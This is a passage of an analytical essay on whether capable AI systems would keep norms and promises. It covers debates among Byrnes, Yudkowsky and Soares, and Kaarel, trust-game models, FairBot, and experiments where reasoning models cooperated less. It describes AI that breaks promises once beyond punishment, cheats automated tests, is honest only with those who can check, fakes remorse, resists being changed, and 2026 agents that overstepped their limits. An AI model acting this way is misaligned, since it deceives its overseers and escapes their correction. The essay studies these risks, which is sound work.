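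In another version, a single AI reflects on its own preferences, and "the consequentialist preferences will squash the non-consequentialist preferences". Byrnes has seen no compelling case for this. He objects to picturing a norm as a rule that an AI obeys grudgingly while it searches for loopholes, since someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses her full intelligence to be one.

Critics answer that norms can fail even when an agent respects them. An AI that objects only to telling lies itself could still build a successor that lies, whereas an AI that wants fewer lies in the world has reason to build an honest one. Similarly, an AI that always asks permission could word each request so persuasively that nobody refuses. Byrnes replies that ordinary ideas of responsibility already cover much of the problem with successors. A man who builds a robot to kill his friend has been a bad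 friend, even though he did not pull the trigger. A norm is therefore more likely to last if the agent understands it broadly, and a narrowly worded one probably would not last.

The remaining version is that if developers train AI by keeping whichever system earns the most reward, they may end up with one that deliberately pursues reward and cares about nothing else. Byrnes takes this version most seriously, at least where the reward depends only on visible behaviour.

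He also rejects the argument that any agent with preferences about conduct will waste its resources. A diner might pay a cent to swap his pineapple pizza for a mushroom one, then another cent to swap back. The diner is wasting money if he cares only about which pizza he eats, but if he enjoys making the waiter run, he is paying for entertainment. The argument assumes that only the final pizza matters, which is what it was supposed to prove.

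Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply similar reasoning to promises in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, their book on superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans). They imagine a young AI that people could still shut down. In return for permission to grow, it agrees to spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future that people would consider wonderful. Yudkowsky and Soares expect it to break the agreement because it probably wouldn't value promise-keeping for its own sake and, once nobody could punish it, would have no practical reason to keep its word.

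They present this as a strong default, and Byrnes thinks a superintelligence could have preferences about conduct as well as outcomes. The claim that strong optimizers must lose their norms is stronger than either position.

### Natural selection as a counterexample

Natural selection rewards only reproductive success, yet it produced people who return money to strangers and keep promises that nobody can check. Selection for results therefore doesn't always remove norms of conduct.

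The first step wrongly assumes that the agents who get the best results are those who choose by results. In the trust game, a trustee known to choose by results earns less than one known to be bound. Getting better at spotting profitable exceptions would not help the trustee who chooses by results, because trustors avoid him for being willing to take them.

Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that human honour exists because natural selection is crude. In their explanation, promises are useful because people deal with each other repeatedly, but the benefits of a good reputation come much later. Selection had difficulty producing people who kept their word only when their reputation was at stake, so it produced a general distaste for cheating instead. They call honour "a specific weird hack" and doubt that AI training would produce the same one. An AI could get the benefits of honour without having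 the feeling, just as it could investigate surprising things without enjoying murder mysteries.

If they are right, a better optimizer would replace general honesty with selective honesty. Frank's account implies the opposite wherever others can read a person's disposition, because a selectively honest person would lose partners. The human evidence does not settle which account is correct. The chance of meeting again does not easily explain Vanberg's results on promises, but selfish players earned more in Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment.

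In the models of evolving preferences, selection favours some departure from caring only about material payoffs when others can observe a player's preferences, but not when preferences are hidden and people meet at random. Neither result relies on selection being crude, so stronger selection would not reverse them. It would only make agents fit their circumstances more closely. Norms of conduct therefore depend less on how strong selection is than on what others can see and how they respond.

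### What training rewards

In human evolution, a person's success depended partly on whether partners chose to trust them. AI training need not include such a partner. If a developer rewards an AI when its programs pass automated tests, an honest solution and an undetected cheat earn the same reward. The human case shows that selection for results can produce norms, but only where following the norms improves the results.

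In Byrnes's account of how training could affect language models, the models first learn to imitate human text. Kind behaviour in such text usually doesn't turn into betrayal when circumstances change, so imitation gives the models a good deal of lasting kindness. Developers then reward pleasant behaviour. This removes much of the rudeness, but it cannot separate an AI that will stay kind from one that will turn on people when it gets the chance, because both behave the same way during training. Finally, developers reward success at difficult tasks, where cheating sometimes works.

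Suppose a model starts with 60 sincerely kind tendencies, 10 that are kind only until an opportunity arises, and 30 rude ones. Rewarding kindness removes the rude tendencies and leaves six sincere ones for every opportunistic one. If the opportunistic tendencies then succeed at 90 percent of tasks and the sincere ones at 60 percent, and each grows in proportion to its success, the opportunistic ones are in the majority after five rounds. If developers fixed the tests so that cheating never helped, the ratio would stay at six to one. Byrnes expects better tests to reduce the problem but does not know whether they can eliminate it.

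Developers have one advantage over natural selection because they can decide what to reward. Byrnes thinks human brains develop compassion and respect for norms through internal rewards that depend on more than visible behaviour. He is trying to find an equivalent for AI, but says nobody yet knows how to write one.

### Do the human conditions carry over?

Human commitments can pay off when partners are free to refuse, can read a person's disposition, and are hard to fool. It also helps that people cannot easily remove their own conscience or become too powerful to need anyone's trust. An advanced AI might meet only some of these conditions.

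People and companies can stop using an AI system they distrust, so partner choice could favour reliable systems. If many copies of one system are in use, a breach by one is evidence about all of them. Suppose there are 1,000 copies, each of which can earn 2 by dealing honestly or 6 by cheating, and the system's future business is worth 2,000. If one copy cheats, the system gains 4, but a 1 percent chance of discovery means an expected loss of 20. If all the copies cheat together, the system gains 4,000 and loses at most 2,000. Dealing with many people at once therefore discourages small betrayals more than a large, coordinated one.

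This kind of honesty protects a reputation and would end when the reputation stopped mattering. Byrnes criticises the idea that an agent with reason to cooperate in 95 percent of situations will also cooperate in the other 5 percent. He thinks most people would, because their social instincts make them care about norms for their own sake. An agent without those instincts would learn which situations gave it reason to cooperate, and cooperate only in those.

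Developers can inspect an AI's internal parameters, which nobody can do with the brain of a person they are deciding whether to trust, but they may not understand what they find. Yudkowsky and Soares add that people would have to predict how the AI would decide after it had become much more capable, which is harder than finding out whether it currently intends to keep a promise. The AI could sincerely intend to keep its promise and be wrong about what it would do later. If it offered people tools for checking its honesty, they would have to check those tools too.

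Moral emotions are also easier for an AI to fake. Guilt is hard for a person to fake if the same emotion causes both the blush and the reluctance to cheat. A language model can learn to write like a remorseful person from text alone, and nothing guarantees that whatever produces the words will also restrain its actions.

A person who regrets a promise usually still feels guilty about breaking it. An AI might be able to change the motives that would lead it to keep a promise, or build a successor without them. Yudkowsky and Soares compare a young AI's promise to one made at age four, which most adults would not feel obliged to keep. The comparison is imperfect, since a child doesn't understand what she is promising, and a capable AI might. But like the child, the AI may change a great deal before it has to keep its promise, while trustees in laboratory games are still much the same people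 when the time comes to pay.

Power may matter most to whether people keep their commitments. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that European governments broke treaties with Native American tribes once the tribes could no longer resist, and that people who rise to power often betray their backers. They see these as cases in which one side had reached the last round of the game. They also acknowledge that some rulers rewarded foreign supporters generously, so power does not always lead to betrayal. Laboratory evidence is of limited use here. Most of Charness and Dufwenberg's trustees kept promises that nobody could enforce, but doing so cost them only a few dollars.

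Schelling suggested dividing an exchange into small instalments when the temptation to cheat is large. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that two superintelligences could do something similar by building a third that they both trust and gradually transferring power to it. People may be unable to do this with an AI if a small transfer of power would let it take the rest.

### How reliable would a test have to be?

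In the trust game, keeping faith does better than cheating only if trustors trust cheats less than a third as often as they trust faithful people. The threshold is easier to meet in the agreement with a young AI. If a faithful AI keeps half of the universe's resources and a cheat takes everything, keeping faith does better if people release cheats less than half as often as faithful AIs. If the AI promises to give up only a tenth of the resources, people can release cheats almost 90 percent as often, so even a test that is poor at telling cheats from faithful AIs could make keeping faith worthwhile for the AI.

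The difficulty is on the human side. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of a used car that costs $8,000. It is worth $10,000 if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so a buyer should be more than 80 percent sure that it works. Releasing an AI is a much worse gamble. Suppose people gain 1 by releasing a faithful AI and lose 99 by releasing a cheat. They should then be more than 99 percent sure that an AI is faithful before releasing it. Suppose also that one AI in ten is faithful, and that a test passes 90 percent of the faithful ones.

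| Share of cheats that pass the test | Chance that an AI that passes is faithful | Should people release it? |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 17% | No |
| 5% | 67% | No |
| 1% | 91% | No |
| 0.1% | 99% | Yes, just |

A test that passes 5 percent of cheats would greatly benefit faithful AIs if people acted on it. But people would be foolish to do so, and if they release no AIs, neither the faithful ones nor the cheats gain anything. People move up the table as faking improves and down it as verification improves. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why a level of readability that might support trust between people could be useless for an irreversible decision.

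### Agents that can read each other's code

Verification could in principle become far better than anything humans have used on one another. Game theorists have studied prisoner's dilemmas in which each player submits a program that reads the other program's code before choosing a move. In a program equilibrium, no player could do better by submitting a different program. The simplest cooperative program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, so even a trivial difference in the code prevents cooperation.

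Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, designed a more flexible program called FairBot, which cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate instead of waiting for each other indefinitely, which follows from a result in mathematical logic. Under Löb's theorem, if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would cause both to cooperate, so such a proof exists. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, this works even if the two FairBots have different code in different programming languages.

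Mimics can't exploit FairBot, because it responds to what the other program will do and not to a sign that a cheat could copy. It cooperates with other FairBots and defects against programs that always defect. With the payoffs from Frank's model, FairBots each earn 4 with each other, while a program that always defects earns only 2 against them. Two selfish players choosing their programs would therefore do well to choose FairBot. This is a clear counterexample to the claim that more capable reasoning must undermine cooperation, because FairBot uses reasoning about the other program to cooperate safely.

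The result is about small programs in a fully specified game. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that no known theorem can establish that an AI acting in an unknown environment will be good for people. They also expect superintelligences to be able to read each other long before people can read them. Better verification might then make AIs faithful to one another without making them faithful to humans.

### Keeping faith only with those who can tell

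A program called PrudentBot shows how those who cannot read others could be exploited. It cooperates with programs that provably cooperate with it, but defects against some that would cooperate whatever it did. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a realistic AI to behave similarly. They compare such an AI to a used-car dealer who is honest with mechanics and sells broken cars to everyone else.

Suppose half of all trustors are experts who can tell exactly how a trustee will treat them, and the other half trust everyone. A trustee who is honest only with the experts earns 2 from each expert and 6 from each of the others, an average of 4. One who is honest with everybody averages 2, and one who always cheats averages 3. Selective honesty is therefore the most profitable, and the experts have no reason to complain because the trustee always treats them well.

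Experts could protect other trustors by refusing to deal with anyone who cheats. The selective trustee would then do no better than an ordinary cheat, and honoring everyone's trust would be the best disposition once experts made up more than two thirds of trustors. People sometimes judge prospective partners by how they treat third parties, as in Jordan and colleagues' punishment experiments. In the case of AI, auditors or governments that can check a system would refuse to use it if it deceived the public, even if it never deceived them.

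An agent also has to judge who can tell that it is cheating. Suppose it gains 4 by cheating but loses 36 in later dealings if anyone finds out. Cheating benefits it only if the chance of discovery is below one in nine. If it often misjudges who would find out, it may do better to be honest with everyone. People's poor judgment of when others will find out may have helped make human conscience apply to dealings with everyone. A more capable agent would probably make fewer such mistakes.

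This possibility divided participants in a debate about *Honorable AI*, an essay by a writer who uses the name Kaarel. The essay proposes finding an AI about as capable as a talented human that would keep its promises even in extreme situations. People would ask it to prevent all attempts to build advanced AI for 1,000 years and then leave, keeping half of the universe for itself. If it promised, they would let it become more capable. Kaarel has no version of the plan that anyone could carry out in time, and offers it mainly to argue that people could in principle build a powerful AI that was good for them.

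Kaarel thinks that such honour could arise fairly naturally in an AI that never lies and can turn itself into an agent that will do what it has decided to promise. When people make their offer, the AI cannot falsely accept. If it prefers the agreement to nothing, it has to become an agent that will keep its word before it can say yes.

The commenter TsviBT objected that the human version of honesty is natural only for "very bounded minds". A more capable mind would gain more by being honest with those who could tell whether it was lying and dishonest with those who could not. The driver in the hitchhiker case can read the traveller well, but people would not be good at reading an alien mind. TsviBT also asked whether honour would be right in every case. If a species that ate its own babies wanted such a promise from him, and tricking it would work, perhaps he should trick it.

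Kaarel replied that a more capable AI might keep the promises it had already made even if it stopped being honest in new dealings with minds at its own level that could not read it well. The plan only requires the AI to keep its earlier promise. It would make that promise while it was roughly as capable as the people it was dealing with, and it might not need to become much more capable to carry out the task. People could make limits on self-improvement part of the agreement. Kaarel thinks most people would fail to preserve their values if they suddenly had many ways to improve themselves, but that a careful person could succeed.

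Kaarel also argued that an agent gains by being known to honour agreements even with those who can't read it, because it then receives more offers. It could pretend to have this policy, but it would have to deceive its own companions too, which would make it harder to think and plan with them. TsviBT was unconvinced, saying he would generally keep commitments to other people because he values them, not because of an abstract decision theory. With unfamiliar aliens, he might act as though he were fully committed and then reconsider when he was wiser.

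The human record gives each of them some support. People often keep promises when nobody can check, as Kaarel's argument requires. But the treaties show that the same people may treat outsiders much worse than their own group, and a group can condemn lying among its members while admiring those who deceive its enemies. An agent's honour towards outsiders is most reliable when its own companions would see a betrayal as evidence of how it might treat them.

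Finding such an AI would still be very difficult. Kaarel suggests that at least one in ten billion human-level minds produced by evolution on different planets might be honourable enough. At that rate, even if every honourable mind passed a test, fewer than one in ten billion of the others could pass if most of the minds that passed were to be honourable. One commenter on *Honorable AI* was more hopeful, because researchers can run the same AI thousands of times without it remembering earlier tests. Kaarel warned that the test would become much less reliable if the AIs realised that someone outside was looking for honourable ones, because they would then have a reason to pretend.

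### Norms that survive but are not safe

Human-like commitments in a powerful AI might not make people safer. Human commitments include threats as well as promises, and an AI committed to retaliating against anyone who tried to change it would be dangerous even though it followed a stable norm. Partiality would also be a problem, because an AI that was completely loyal to its owner would be more useful to a criminal owner than one that sometimes refused.

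In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro argues that moral rules meant to prevent harm could also be dangerous. Many deontologists think the reasons against causing harm are much stronger than the reasons for providing a similar benefit. Suppose harms count ten times as much as benefits, and a typical life contains 8 units of good and 1 of bad. Creating that life then scores 8 − 10, or −2, although that person may be glad to exist. An AI that followed this rule strictly would conclude that having children is wrong.

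Such an AI might only refuse to help people reproduce, but D'Alessandro notes that some versions of deontology require agents to prevent their own future wrongs. If the AI expected people to use it to settle the galaxy and create new beings there, it might try to stop them first. On one interpretation of its duty, it could justify disabling about ten billion people to avoid helping to create 10^23 others.

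Adding an absolute ban on dangerous acts would not easily solve the problem. Almost every act has some chance of causing serious harm, so a ban on any risk would leave the AI unable to act. If the ban applied only above a certain level of risk, the AI would need guidance for cases where every option exceeded that level. It would have to know, for instance, that causing a thousand deaths is better than causing human extinction.

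D'Alessandro does not conclude that moral training is pointless. He points out that a person whose theory seemed to recommend extinction would probably doubt the theory for that reason, and that people cannot rely on an AI to do the same. His examples are less worrying for an AI committed mainly to keeping agreements and not deceiving anyone, though its safety would still depend on what it had agreed to and with whom.

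### Do language models cooperate less when they reason?

Experiments on people gave little reason to think that a few seconds of reflection makes them selfish, but early experiments on language models suggest that reflection does make the models selfish. In 2025, Yuxuan Li and Hirokazu Shirado compared ordinary language models with reasoning models, which developers train to work through intermediate steps before answering. Their paper, *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, borrows its title from Rand, Greene and Nowak's.

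In the main game, each player has 100 points and can either keep them all or put them all into a fund that is doubled and shared equally. In a group of four, everyone ends with 200 if all contribute and 100 if none do. A player who keeps her points while the other three contribute ends with 250. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed 96 percent of the time, while its reasoning model o1 contributed 20 percent of the time.

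The two models also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone does not show that reasoning made the difference. Li and Shirado therefore prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, and five or six steps cut its cooperation nearly in half. They found a similar contrast between other developers' reasoning models and ordinary models. Reasoning models were also less willing to punish selfish players, and groups with more of them earned less in total over repeated play.

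David Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. They had language models play a repeated game in which the models contributed to a common fund and chose between a group that let members sanction one another and a group that did not. Some ordinary models reached and maintained high levels of cooperation, but OpenAI's o1 series of reasoning models did much worse. Other models gradually stopped cooperating or followed a fixed strategy whatever happened.

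The single games fit the erosion claim, but they lack the conditions under which commitment benefits the one who commits. Nobody could tell how a model was disposed to act before deciding whether to deal with it, so contributing only reduced its own points. GPT-4o may have contributed because it was imitating generous people, and reasoning may have made the higher-scoring choice more obvious.

The repeated games fit the claim less well. A strong optimizer should not keep choosing a strategy that leaves it and its partners poorer when cooperation is available. Groups with more reasoning models did worse, so these models seem to have identified the immediate gain from selfishness without adequately accounting for how others would respond. More capable models might correct this mistake, or they might learn to cooperate only until the last round. GPT-4o and o1 date from 2024, and developers have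 since released much more capable models, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

A better test would let partners inspect a model's record or reasoning before choosing whether to deal with it. Researchers could then make betrayal much more profitable in some rounds and see whether reasoning models still kept their promises. They could also tell some models truthfully that nobody would learn of a betrayal. If models kept their promises only when partners could check, this would support Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction of selective honesty.

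In 2026, developers reported that several AI agents trained to achieve results had overstepped the limits set for them. These incidents bear on the argument about training because they show what can happen when training rewards success but not respect for limits. They do not test the repeated-game argument, because they did not involve a partner who could judge the agent's disposition in advance and refuse to trust it.
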